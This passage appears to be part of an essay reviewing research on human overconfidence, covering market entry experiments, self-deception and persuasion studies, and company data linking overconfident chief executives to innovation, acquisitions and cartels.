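In half of the sessions, the invitation told people that their earnings would depend on their skill, and that they might earn a considerable sum if they were very good. These sessions account for most of the losses. The entrants' combined profit was about $9 lower in the skill rounds than in the random ones among people who had answered an ordinary invitation, and $27 lower among those whose invitation mentioned skill. In the latter group, successful entrants gained $50 a round and unsuccessful ones lost about $63.

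Camerer and Lovallo attribute this gap to reference-group neglect, which means judging one's chances without allowing for the fact that the other entrants were also selected for skill. A student who knows more about sport than exactly 75 per cent of students can expect about three of 13 randomly chosen rivals to beat him, so he will probably make money if the market has room for six. But if the 13 came because they too are in the top quarter, all of them will beat him. He is right about his knowledge and his rank among students in general, and wrong only about his rank among the entrants.

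People might also enter too often because they expect few others to do so. To check, Camerer and Lovallo had the players forecast the number of entrants in each round, and used each forecast to calculate how much the average entrant would make. The players who entered the skill rounds did not expect few others to enter. According to *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015), entrants expected to make money themselves and expected the other entrants to lose money.

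### Two attempts to repeat the result

Six of the eight original sessions consisted entirely of men. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with equal numbers of men and women, first with 118 people in New Zealand and then with 112 in the Czech Republic. The table shows the entrants' average combined profit per round. The amounts are in US dollars, New Zealand dollars and tens of Czech crowns, so the successful entrants share 50 units in each experiment.

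| Experiment and invitation | Profit when ranks are random | Profit when ranks depend on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary invitation | 19.8 | 10.8 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, invitation mentions skill | 14.0 | −13.1 |
| New Zealand, ordinary invitation | 25.2 | 23.8 |
| New Zealand, invitation mentions skill | 33.3 | 28.5 |
| Czech Republic, ordinary invitation | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| Czech Republic, invitation mentions skill | 21.0 | 20.4 |

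In the two new experiments, profits were again lower in the skill rounds, but never by more than 5, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Entrants made money on average, whichever invitation they had answered. In New Zealand, mentioning skill in the invitation reduced entry, because women who answered that invitation entered 27 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for women who answered the ordinary one. The women had reason to be careful, since they did worse than the men on the sports and current events quiz. The Czech experiment replaced the quiz with adding up numbers, at which men and women did equally well, and mentioning skill made no difference to entry.

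Danková and Servátka conclude that the original result doesn't hold for a population of both sexes. But their data don't show that men were responsible for it, because men did not respond significantly more than women in either experiment when ranks depended on skill. The test of reference-group neglect was also weak, since the people who answered the skill invitation did no better at the tasks than everyone else, so there was no stronger group to neglect. The experiments do show that the large losses reported in 1999 are not a general feature of the game.

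### Neglecting rivals and misjudging them

Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied people who had founded a firm, professionals who had considered founding one but decided against it, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups decided mainly by judging their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. Deciding this way can keep people out of a market as well as draw them in. According to Collins, in *Overconfidence*, the experiment produced excess entry only when the industry looked easy, and too few people entered when it looked hard.

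Cain and colleagues tested which kind of overconfidence is responsible. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, divided them into groups of 40, and had each person choose one quiz to compete on. One quiz carried a $90 prize and the other $45, and people who ranked higher among those who chose the same quiz had a better chance of winning its prize. If people had maximized their expected winnings, about two thirds would have chosen the quiz with the bigger prize. Instead, 70 per cent chose the easy quiz when it carried the $90 prize, and 64 per cent chose it when it carried the $45 prize. In the second case, those competing on the easy quiz could expect to win an average of $1.76 each, and those on the hard quiz $6.21.

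People underestimated their scores on the easy quiz, where they got about 7 out of 10 and thought they had got 6, and overestimated them on the hard quiz, where they got 3.6 and thought they had got 4.6. But they believed they had beaten the others on the easy quiz and done slightly worse than the others on the hard one. Their choice of quiz followed from how highly they ranked themselves, so overplacement explains their preference for the easy quiz better than overestimation does. Overplacement doesn't explain everything, though, since Cain and colleagues calculated that only 46 per cent of people had chosen the competition that was worth more to them by their own estimates.

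In a second experiment, with another 160 people, participants could take a 10 per cent chance of $15 instead of competing. Only 15 per cent did so, and 64 per cent still chose the easy quiz. Of the 103 people who chose it, 81 would have done better on the hard one. Half of the participants had to estimate everyone's scores and choices before making their own choice, but this made no difference. Cain and colleagues conclude that the main problem is underestimating competitors rather than forgetting about them. Practice may not help much either. They cite an earlier experiment in which excess entry into easy contests persisted through 12 rounds of full feedback.

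The people who entered the hard quiz thought they were better at it than others. Based on this result, Cain and colleagues argue that entrepreneurs in difficult industries are so confident, even though most people underrate themselves on difficult tasks, because those who underrate themselves don't enter.

They also compared the rate at which new firms had started in each of 118 industries with how easy 277 people thought it would be to succeed there. The rate was higher in the industries that looked easier. Restaurants and bars, for example, gained 446 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones, and livestock farming gained 130. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because a high rate of entry isn't necessarily excessive, and people may think an industry is easy because so many firms enter it.

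Grieco and Hogarth propose a different explanation, in which overconfidence "plays no role". They argue that people like bets with unclear odds when the uncertainty concerns something they feel competent at. A sports fan might therefore enter the quiz rounds without overrating his chances. Camerer and Lovallo's random rounds control for a liking for risk, but not for this preference. Grieco and Hogarth's experiment supported their explanation, although they also found reference-group neglect.

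### When rating oneself above average is rational

In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) challenge the best-known evidence for overplacement, which is that most people rate themselves above average at easy tasks such as driving. They show that most people could rate themselves this way even if everyone drew correct conclusions from limited information.

Suppose 100 drivers don't know how good they are. Fifty are good and never have an accident, and fifty are bad and have a 40 per cent chance of an accident each year. After a year, 20 bad drivers have had an accident and know that they are bad. Of the other 80, 50 are good and 30 are bad, so each is right to think he has a 62.5 per cent chance of being in the better half. Eighty of the 100 drivers will therefore say, without any error of reasoning, that they are probably better than most.

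A hard task has the opposite effect. If the drivers instead take a test that good drivers pass 40 per cent of the time and bad drivers never pass, 20 pass and learn that they are good. The other 80 correctly conclude that they are probably in the worse half.

So an experiment can show overconfidence by measuring how sure people are that they are above average, but not by counting how many think so. If the 80 accident-free drivers were each 75 per cent sure of being in the better half, their beliefs would imply that it contained 60 drivers, but it has room for only 50.

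Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015), in *Does the Better‐Than‐Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, used tests that allow for this argument. In two experiments with easy quizzes, people overplaced themselves by more than a rational population that cared only about money would. The argument therefore doesn't fully explain overplacement, at least on easy tasks. The extra overplacement could still come from people who enjoy betting on themselves, as in Grieco and Hogarth's explanation.

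Overconfidence can also last among people who learn rationally. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024) models people whose effort and ability reinforce each other. How much they learn from a result depends on how hard they tried, which depends on how able they think they are. They therefore correct overconfidence and underconfidence at different speeds, and either can persist, depending on how effort affects the spread of results.

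None of this easily explains the losses in Camerer and Lovallo's game. People with accurate beliefs can be uncertain about their rank, but on average they win what they expect to win, and those who expect to lose stay out and keep their $10. Yet the entrants who answered the skill invitation together lost about $13 a round. Unless they were willing to lose money for the pleasure of competing, they had misjudged their chances.

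These entry experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that overconfidence is generally beneficial. When it affected entry at all, it cost the entrants money or led them to miss a better opportunity. However, everyone in these games chooses at the same time and nobody can see how confident the others are, so overconfidence cannot deter rivals. The games test only the direct effect of the false belief, which is harmful in a crowded market.

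### An experimental asset market

In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, 112 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, traded in groups of eight, where they could react to one another. In each three-minute round, they bought and sold an asset that would pay either 300 or 100 points with equal probability. Before trading, each person saw two balls drawn from a bag, and the colours hinted at the outcome. The hints were right 60 per cent of the time for some bags and 80 per cent of the time for others.

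In some markets, everyone had hints of the same quality. In others, half the traders had better hints, and everyone knew it. In the most realistic markets, traders knew the quality of their own hints but not of anyone else's.

The experimenters measured confidence in three ways. Traders stated the probability that the asset would pay 300, said what it was worth to them, and predicted how their profit would rank. A trader whose two 60 per cent hints both point to 300 should put the probability at 69 per cent and the value at about 238. If he says 80 per cent, or 258, he is treating his hints as more accurate than they are, which is overprecision. The two measures of overprecision were correlated (0.52 among inexperienced traders), but neither was strongly related to how far traders overrated their rank.

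Overconfidence reduced earnings most clearly among experienced traders who didn't know how good the others' hints were. For each point by which a trader's valuation was too extreme, his profit for the round was 4.3 points lower. Valuing the asset at 258 instead of 238 would lower his expected profit by about 86 points, or a sixth.

Among experienced traders, each point of overconfidence came with a loss of 1.4 points in markets where everyone had the weaker hints, and a gain of only 0.7 in markets where everyone knew that hints were mixed. The paper describes overconfidence as boosting profits in both, but its estimates for these markets are differences from the market with unknown hints, and have to be added to the estimate for that market to get the figures above. These figures are uncertain, since only two groups of experienced traders took part in each setting. Among inexperienced traders,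 overconfidence had no significant effect on profit.

Prices generally moved too little in response to the traders' combined information. When experienced traders knew that hints were mixed, the price came closer to the correct value if they were more overconfident on average. But when they didn't know how good the others' hints were, overconfidence moved the price further away. More accurate prices help anyone who relies on them, though the overconfident traders earned little or no extra profit from them.

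The experiment did not reproduce the conditions under which overconfidence is profitable in Kyle and Wang's model, since the overconfident traders didn't trade more than others and nobody could see anyone else's beliefs. Participants overrated their rank in profit about as much after trading as before it, contrary to Alchian's view that competition corrects such errors. One possible reason given in the paper is that overconfident traders didn't reliably lose money.

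## Experiments on self-deception and persuasion

Participants in the entry games and the asset market could not see how confident the others were, so their confidence could not have persuaded anyone. Other experiments have tested von Hippel and Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves so they can deceive others better.

The theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others predicts that those who need to persuade will change what they privately believe, since changing only what they say would be ordinary lying. It also predicts that believers will persuade better than people who make the same claim without believing it. Otherwise a false belief would do its usual harm without any benefit. Even if both predictions are correct, the belief might have changed for a reason other than its usefulness. Someone preparing a case spends most of the time on their own arguments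 and may end up convinced by them.

### Paying people to say what they believe

People about to be interviewed have a reason to talk themselves up, so asking them how good they are doesn't reveal much. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore asked in private and paid for accuracy. Participants took an intelligence test in groups of four, and each then stated the probability of being in the group's top two. The computer drew a percentage at random. If the drawn percentage was higher than the stated one, the participant got a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning €3. If it was lower, the participant won €3 only by being in the top two.

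Suppose a participant thinks his chance is 50 per cent but says 70. If the computer draws 60, his payment depends on his test result, which he expects to pay off half the time, and he misses a ticket that would have paid off 60 per cent of the time. If he says 30 and the computer draws 40, he gets a 40 per cent ticket when he could have had an even chance. He therefore does best by stating what he believes.

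However, with a €3 prize, a participant who overstates his chance by 20 percentage points loses only about 6 cents on average, and he might happily give that up to look good to the experimenters or to feel good about himself. The answers were confidential, which removes one reason to show off. A later experiment with debaters was a stronger test because it raised the prize to see whether people's answers moved back towards the truth.

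### Convincing an employer

In the main experiment, 288 people spent ten minutes on 15 picture puzzles. Schwardmann and van der Weele told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short interviews that they had done well. The other half would play the employers but did not yet know about the interviews. On average, the contestants put their chance of being in the top two of their group of four at 62.0 per cent, and the future employers put theirs at 57.8 per cent. Accurate estimates would average 50 per cent.

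This gap of 4.2 points is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it loses significance without one future employer who put the chance at 5 per cent. A follow-up experiment with 400 people is more convincing. Contestants averaged 60.8 per cent and the comparison group 54.4 per cent (p < 0.01). The prospect of an interview therefore accounts for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence in the main experiment and more than half in the follow-up.

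Confident contestants may also differ from modest ones in charm or looks, so comparing the two groups can't show whether confidence itself persuades. The researchers therefore gave each contestant a hint about whether he was in the top two, in the form of a ball drawn by computer. If he was, the ball came from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and if he wasn't, it came from an urn with 5 black and 15 red. On average, one contestant in four got a misleading hint, so equally able people began their interviews with different beliefs purely by chance. Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and told each one the probability that he was in the top two. He said nothing else, but the employer had a few seconds to study his face. The employers earned money for accurate ratings.

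Contestants who drew a black ball got ratings 5.7 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than contestants of the same rank who drew a red one. Each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by about a third of a point, though the plausible range is 0.07 to 0.57. The prospect of an interview adds 4 to 6 points of confidence, which would then raise the rating by 1 or 2 points.

Some of this came from the number that contestants stated. Among contestants who stated the same number, one more point of private belief still went with a rating 0.29 points higher, which fits the idea that a sincere speaker's face and voice help him. One more point in the stated number went with a rating 0.28 points higher. That second figure is only a correlation, because contestants chose what to say, but it suggests that a lie works about half as well as a claim the speaker believes. This supports the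 theory, which requires belief to add something, but it also means that contestants can gain by claiming more than they believe.

Each employer's four ratings had to add up to 200, so confidence could raise one contestant's rating only if another's fell. Each contestant has a reason to be overconfident, but the contestants as a group gain nothing from it, as with the duopolists who both hire optimists. The employers' ratings also follow confidence that has little to do with ability.

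In a third of the sessions, the employers first took a three-minute lesson on the signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. Contestants' private confidence then did not improve their ratings, but those who really were in the top two got ratings about 14 points higher. By chance, hardly any contestants in those sessions got a misleading hint, so their beliefs closely matched their ability, and Schwardmann and van der Weele decline to draw conclusions from the result. If it were reliable, it would mean that listeners can protect themselves with little training.

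### Looking for convenient evidence

People can come to believe what suits them by being selective about which true information they look up. In *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2025), participants had either to judge their own test performance accurately or to convince a group of peers that they had done well. Those who had to convince others overestimated themselves more. When they could look up information about their performance, they searched in ways that brought them more good news, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. The 600 participants were online workers who communicated in writing, so faces and voices can't explain the result. The shift in belief was small, about two thirds of a question on a scale that ran up to 31.

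Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, studied people's beliefs about someone else. As Scientific American describes the experiment, participants watched short videos of a man, stopping whenever they liked, and then wrote about him. Some earned more if they convinced readers that he was likeable. Those who had to praise him stopped sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They also came to like him more, and readers found their essays more convincing. Participants could bias their beliefs by choosing when to stop watching, without suppressing anything they already knew.

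### Debaters who believe their side

In competitive debating, a draw decides which side of a motion each team argues. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this to test whether arguing for a position changes private beliefs outside the laboratory. They surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and completed the written survey before they spoke.

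Across all the motions, debaters put the probability of facts that favoured the motion 7.2 percentage points higher if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. For a motion regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters arguing for a motion also put the chance that its side would win most of the debates in other rooms 5.9 percentage points higher. This estimate excluded their own room, so their opinion of their own talent didn't affect it. Debaters gave slightly more money to charities that suited their side, but this difference could easily be chance.

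These are beliefs about the world, whereas the contestants' beliefs were about themselves. They are therefore closer to risk optimism than to overconfidence.

At the two online tournaments, some answers could win €5 and others €50. The chance of winning fell with the square of the error, so overstating a probability by 20 points lowered the expected winnings by 20 cents with the small prize and €2 with the large one, if that answer was one of the few that counted for payment. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one, so the debaters don't seem to have been misreporting those beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0. That drop might be chance, but debaters might also have overstated their confidence out of loyalty to the team.

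Hearing the other side for an hour changed little. Debaters could list more arguments for their opponents afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the gap in factual beliefs was still 5.1 points. About four fifths of that gap remained on the second day of the online tournaments. Debaters with more than the median experience had a gap in factual beliefs of 4 points, against 10 for the others, but they were just as biased about which side would win. The adjudicators, who come from the same community, predicted the effect well and even overestimated the gap in factual beliefs, so people can evidently know about this bias and still have it.

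The evidence that the shift helped the debaters is much weaker. Those whose beliefs fit their side got slightly higher scores from the adjudicators, but the relationship could be due to chance. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, could not recompute that result, because publishing the individual scores would have revealed who the debaters were. The main findings held in all their checks. For example, the gap in factual beliefs was 6.2 points after they controlled for debaters' beliefs at the start of the tournament.

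Brunetti and colleagues also found that the shift came almost entirely from debaters arguing for a motion, whose beliefs moved 9.3 points towards it, while those arguing against a motion didn't move away from it. If so, a project's advocates would be more prone to the bias than its critics. But this finding depends on which belief is taken as neutral. Schwardmann and colleagues used the beliefs of the online adjudicators, who had no side to defend. The adjudicators' average was 54.6, between the 60.5 of debaters arguing for a motion and the 51.5 of those arguing against it, which suggests that both sides had moved.

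### Self-deception or a side effect

Schwardmann and colleagues say they can't determine from their experiment whether beliefs shifted because that helps people persuade or as a by-product of preparing to argue. While preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounts for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence, so some of the effect probably occurs because debaters don't notice that their set of arguments is lopsided. The title of a 2025 paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, states this objection, and Zhang and Rand (2024) designed a study around the same question in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*.

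In their follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or wanting to seem consistent, and found no evidence for them, but they did find suggestive evidence for a persuasion motive. A sharper test would be whether people deceive themselves more when they expect their listeners to be good at spotting lies. The sessions with trained employers could not be used to test this because the contestants didn't know about the training.

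If the shift is a by-product, it should affect anyone who argues a case for a living, even where sincerity brings no advantage. Asking people to work out the opposing case might then reduce it. If people instead deceive themselves because it benefits them, they have a reason to avoid that exercise.

The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. The table gives it in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. In Babcock and colleagues' 1995 mock trial, participants who knew which side they would represent before they read the case file disagreed more about a fair settlement than those who found out afterwards.

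| Experiment | Belief | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mock trial, original (1995) | fair settlement | 1.09 |
| Mock trial, repeat (2019) | fair settlement | 0.65 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | own rank in a test | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | own test score | 0.11 |
| Debating tournaments | facts about the motion | 0.26 |
| Debating tournaments | strength of one's side | 0.23 |

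Schwardmann and colleagues found that the debaters' average shift, including the charity question, was about a fifth of the average in seven laboratory studies. To explain the difference, they suggest that journals may prefer to publish large effects and that laboratory researchers pick topics on which people are easy to sway.

Di Tella and colleagues (2015) found that people think worse of others when this gives them an excuse to be less generous. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and didn't find this. If anything, beliefs were biased the other way. The experiment didn't test persuasion, so it isn't direct evidence against von Hippel and Trivers, but it is a reason not to assume that beliefs are always biased towards self-interest.

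### Who gains from showing confidence

People who overrate themselves tend to gain status, meaning respect and influence in a group. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) found this in three studies, in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. A fourth study found that overconfident people gain status because their behavior makes them seem competent. The researchers also found that people who want status more rate themselves more highly, as the theory of self-deception predicts. As in the interviews, one member's gain in status is partly another's loss, and a group that defers to the wrong person may do worse at its task.

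In those groups, members were unlikely to discover how able anyone was. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) reports that overconfident people kept their higher status even after group members learned their true ability. This counts against the view that reality soon corrects overconfidence. If people lose no status when their overconfidence is exposed, they have no social reason to judge themselves accurately.

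The effect of overconfidence depends on how people express it. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had people judge candidates who showed confidence either in words or through their manner, and then revealed how well the candidates had performed. Explicit claims hurt the candidates who had made them. Meikle is quoted in Mendoza College of Business' *When overconfidence Is an asset, and when it's a liability* (2018) as saying that those who had shown their confidence without words "remained the most trusted and desirable choice". Roddel (2018), in *Sidestepping the pitfalls of overconfidence with plausible deniability*, attributes this to deniability. A steady voice doesn't commit the speaker to any particular figure, so listeners can't easily prove the speaker wrong.

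Listeners therefore punish overclaiming when the speaker makes a definite claim and they later see the result. This may reconcile Kennedy's findings with Tenney's, since people working in a group seldom state a number that the others could hold against them.

Confidence can also affect rivals and colleagues. Soldà's summary of this research describes an experiment by Gary Charness and co-authors in which people more often stated high confidence when it would deter a competitor from entering a tournament. They may not have believed what they stated, so this is better evidence of people projecting confidence strategically than of self-deception. In six studies, Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (*The social transmission of overconfidence*, 2021) found that people adjust their self-assessments to the confidence others in their group display. A leader's overconfidence might then spread to the people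 who could correct it.

### Investors, recruits and regulators

The employers in the laboratory had one sentence and a few seconds to judge a stranger. Recruits are probably most like these employers, since recruits often decide after a few meetings and see little of the firm before joining. Investors can read accounts, hire experts and invest in stages, while regulators can demand documents and penalise false statements. Both also deal with the same people repeatedly and can remember earlier promises. Confidence should therefore sway investors and regulators less than it swayed the employers, at least on matters they can check.

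Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common where true ability is hard to measure, competition is fierce and success depends on persuasion. They mention self-employed people who have to win over investors and customers, a description that fits start-up founders well.

Claims about rare disasters are even harder to check. Suppose an executive says his product has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the true figure is 10 per cent. The chance of five years without a disaster would be 99.5 per cent if he were right, and it is 59 per cent at the true risk. Five such years are therefore very weak evidence for his claim, but they give his listeners no reason to punish him. The penalty that Tenney and colleagues found depends on people seeing the result, and here they might see it only when a disaster happens.

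Debaters in the experiments had only 15 minutes with their position and lost a couple of euros at most by believing it. A founder may pitch the same company for years, which gives him more time to convince himself, but he also risks his savings and reputation if he is wrong. The experiments measure how much a false belief helps someone persuade others, but almost none of the harm it does through bad decisions, so they don't show whether the believer ends up better off.

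Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that sellers may become too optimistic about their own products and that entrepreneurs seeking investors may become overconfident, but they call this speculative. The closest laboratory evidence they cite is a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche with 99 participants, in which people who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. There is the same kind of evidence from the personal investments of mortgage insiders during the housing bubble and, more patchily, of AI company leaders.

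## Company data on overconfident chief executives and founders

Unlike the laboratory experiments, company data can show both the harms and the benefits of a leader's confidence. But nobody records what chief executives privately believe, so researchers infer it, mostly from what the executives do with their own money.

### Inferring beliefs from share options

The usual method comes from *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004). It classifies chief executives as overconfident if their handling of their share options shows that they persistently fail to reduce their personal exposure to their company's risk.

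An executive's stock option gives him the right to buy a company share at the price on the day he received the option. It usually lasts ten years, and he can use it after four. Suppose he can buy at $10 and the price has risen by 67 per cent, to $16.70. He can buy the share, sell it and put the $6.70 gain somewhere safer. If he waits and the price falls by 40 per cent, he gains almost nothing. An ordinary investor could sell the option itself, or hedge by betting against the shares, but an executive can do neither, and his job already depends on the company's fortunes. Standard models therefore imply that a reasonably cautious executive with two thirds of his wealth in the company should cash in at least some of his options by this point.

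Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, classify an executive as overconfident if he keeps an option that has gained at least 67 per cent and has five years left, a measure called Holder 67. Another measure, Longholder, is based on whether executives keep an option into its final year.

An executive may also wait for reasons other than overconfidence: he knows something good that investors don't, enjoys risk, wants to postpone tax, procrastinates, or has a board that doesn't like him to sell. Malmendier and Tate tested the first explanation. According to Galasso and Simcoe's summary, executives who held on earned no more than they would have by cashing in and buying a fund that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their optimism was therefore probably not based on inside information.

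Late exercise may also be a sign of poor judgement. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the Longholder measure with detailed assessments of executives' personalities. Late exercisers had traits associated with overconfidence, but also traits associated with lower ability. Measures based on executives' published profit forecasts gave similar results. A late exerciser's firm might therefore do badly because he is less able. Even after controlling for ability, Kaplan and colleagues found that late exercisers' investment depended more on how much cash the firm had, as Malmendier and Tate's theory predicts.

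Bayat, in *Does CEOs Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence*, goes further and rejects the measure, because the decision to hold or exercise options depends considerably on the state of the firm and the market. Giebel, Marvão and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Overconfidence and Collusion*, applied several measures to the same executives, including one based on buying extra shares in the company. Apart from two versions of Holder 67, which overlapped almost completely, the correlations between the measures were only 4 to 18 per cent, so studies that use different measures may largely be classing different people as overconfident.

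### Press descriptions and forecasts

Some researchers count how often journalists describe an executive as confident rather than cautious. This measure is closer to what rivals and investors see, but it may reflect a talent for publicity, or a run of good results that would make anyone sound confident. It also can't distinguish real confidence from confidence projected for strategic reasons.

In *Managerial Overconfidence and Corporate Policies*, Ben-David, Harvey and Graham (2007) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the actual return, but only 36 per cent of the ranges did. The ranges were little more than a third as wide as they should have been, assuming that returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly. Executives whose ranges for the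 market were too narrow also gave overly narrow ranges for their own firms.

Overprecision means setting forecast ranges too narrow, and it doesn't imply that executives were too hopeful. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues analysed 14,800 forecasts by chief financial officers and found that the forecasts were right on average. The officers widened their ranges after a miss, but the ranges were still too narrow. Measures based on stock options are meant to identify people who overrate their company's prospects, so a result found with one kind of measure may not hold for the other.

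### Patents and innovation

Galasso and Simcoe studied 290 large American firms, using data from 1980 to 1994. They weighted each patent by the number of later patents that cited it, as a rough guide to its importance.

| Outcome | Difference under an overconfident chief executive |
|---|---|
| Citation-weighted patents, compared with other firms in the industry | about twice as many |
| The same, allowing for the firm's earlier patenting | 48% more |
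| The same, per dollar of past research spending and with other controls | 28% more |
| Unweighted patents, per dollar of past research spending | about 20% more |
| Research spending | 17–18% more |
| Citations per patent | about 20% more |

The first figure falls by half when the comparison accounts for each firm's earlier patenting, so overconfident executives tend to run firms that were already innovative. The remaining difference is large.

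Galasso and Simcoe explain this with a model in which rivals don't react to the executive. Suppose that half of all executives are talented, and that an executive's pay next year will equal the market's estimate, in per cent, of the chance that he is talented. He gets 50 if he keeps the old strategy. If he innovates, a talented executive succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and in a very competitive industry an untalented one succeeds 15 per cent of the time. He gets 80 if he succeeds, and if he fails he moves to another industry and gets 45. An executive who correctly puts his chance of being talented at 50 per cent expects innovating to bring him 8.1 more than the old strategy, so he innovates if he would put in the effort for less than that. One who puts his chance at 60 per cent expects 9.7 more, so he is willing to put in more effort.

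If competition is weak and an untalented executive succeeds 45 per cent of the time, success is weak evidence of talent and brings only 57. Overconfidence then raises the acceptable cost by just 0.2. As predicted, the link between overconfidence and patents was stronger in more competitive industries. It was also stronger when the chief executive was chairman and president too, which gave him more freedom to act on his beliefs.

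Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found a similar pattern between 1993 and 2003 using both option and press measures. Firms with overconfident executives invested more in innovation and got more patents and citations for a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. Their share returns were more volatile, but their sales, return on assets and market value relative to assets were no lower than other firms'. The extra patents therefore did not seem to hurt shareholders, though they didn't clearly benefit them.

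The board may matter as much as the executive. In *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?*, Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023) found that overconfidence was most strongly linked to breakthrough innovations in firms whose boards were both expert and powerful. Breakthroughs there were 128 per cent above the sample average. Overconfident executives with powerful but inexpert boards produced fewer breakthroughs than those whose boards were neither powerful nor expert.

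### Suppliers and employees

A supplier that builds special equipment for one customer loses most of its investment if the customer fails, so it has good reason to care whether the customer's leader believes in his own plans. Phua, Tham and Wei (2018), in *Are overconfident CEOs better leaders?*, studied suppliers that get at least a tenth of their revenue from one customer. In an average year, 7.2 per cent of the firms in their sample gained such suppliers, and an overconfident chief executive raised that probability by 1.2 percentage points, or about a sixth. Suppliers to firms with overconfident chief executives also spent more on research, especially the smaller suppliers, and stayed with the firm longer. The effect was stronger in industries that need custom-made parts.

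Suppliers responded when an executive held on to his options, but not when he merely sounded confident in the media. In the laboratory interviews, by contrast, the number a contestant stated seemed to sway employers, who had less money at stake and less time to check than suppliers do.

Employees also responded to overconfident chief executives. Phua and colleagues report, in a summary for managers covering 1,921 American companies from 1993 to 2011, that firms with such chief executives had significantly lower staff turnover and that their employees put more of their retirement savings into company shares. Buying these shares helps the firm, but employees who do so can lose their jobs and savings at the same time.

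These results could hold even if the executives were right. Phua and colleagues take their idea of leadership from the economist Benjamin Hermalin, whose leader persuades others by setting an example that requires effort or sacrifice. An accurate leader with good private information could do that too. Phua and colleagues also report that firms with overconfident executives had lower input costs and higher risk-adjusted returns than their competitors. If the shares did better, the executives who held on to their options may have judged their firms correctly. Malmendier and Tate found that executives who exercised late gained nothing by waiting, which suggests overconfidence, but their sample was earlier.

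### Overinvestment, acquisitions and cartels

An overconfident executive overrates both his projects and his company's shares. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will return $95 million, but he expects it to return $110 million. If the company has the cash, he goes ahead and the company loses $5 million. Now suppose another $100 million project will return $110 million, and he expects $125 million. This time he has to sell shares to pay for it. If he thinks the shares are worth 30 per cent more than investors will pay, he believes he is giving away $130 million of stock to raise $100 million, so he turns the project down. Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident executives' investment was significantly more responsive to cash flow, as this reasoning implies. Ben-David and colleagues found that the firms of overprecise executives invested more and used more debt.

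*Essays on CEO Overconfidence* (Yilmaz, 2009) summarises later work by Malmendier and Tate, which found that overconfident executives paid more for the companies they bought and made acquisitions that destroyed value, especially when they didn't need outside finance. Their companies' shares also fell more when they announced a merger. These results may depend on timing, since *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that such executives can earn higher returns during acquisition waves, when many firms are buying others at once.

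Giebel and colleagues examined a different risk, that of being caught in a cartel, a secret agreement between competitors to keep prices high. Suppose that joining one would add $10 million to a firm's annual profit, that hiding it costs $2 million a year, and that this leaves a 10 per cent chance each year of a $100 million fine. The expected cost is $12 million, so an accurate manager stays out. A manager who overrates his skill at hiding the evidence, and puts the chance at 5 per cent, expects a cost of $7 million and joins. His overconfidence about his own precautions leads to risk optimism. Overconfidence can also increase the actual risk, because a manager who thinks a little concealment is enough may do less of it, and so become easier to catch while feeling safer.

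Giebel and colleagues matched records of cartels convicted in the United States with data on nearly 3,000 listed firms, 76 of them cartel members. Depending on the measure, between 28 and 39 per cent of all chief executives counted as overconfident, compared with 48 to 64 per cent in cartel firms. Cartels with at least one overconfident executive lasted 9.96 years on average, and the others 7.80. Those with an overconfident executive were 37 per cent less likely to break up at any given time, but only 15 per cent less likely after controls for industry, year and firm characteristics. All of these cartels were eventually caught, so the data can't be used to measure how overconfidence affects the chance of escaping detection.

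### Do rivals retreat?

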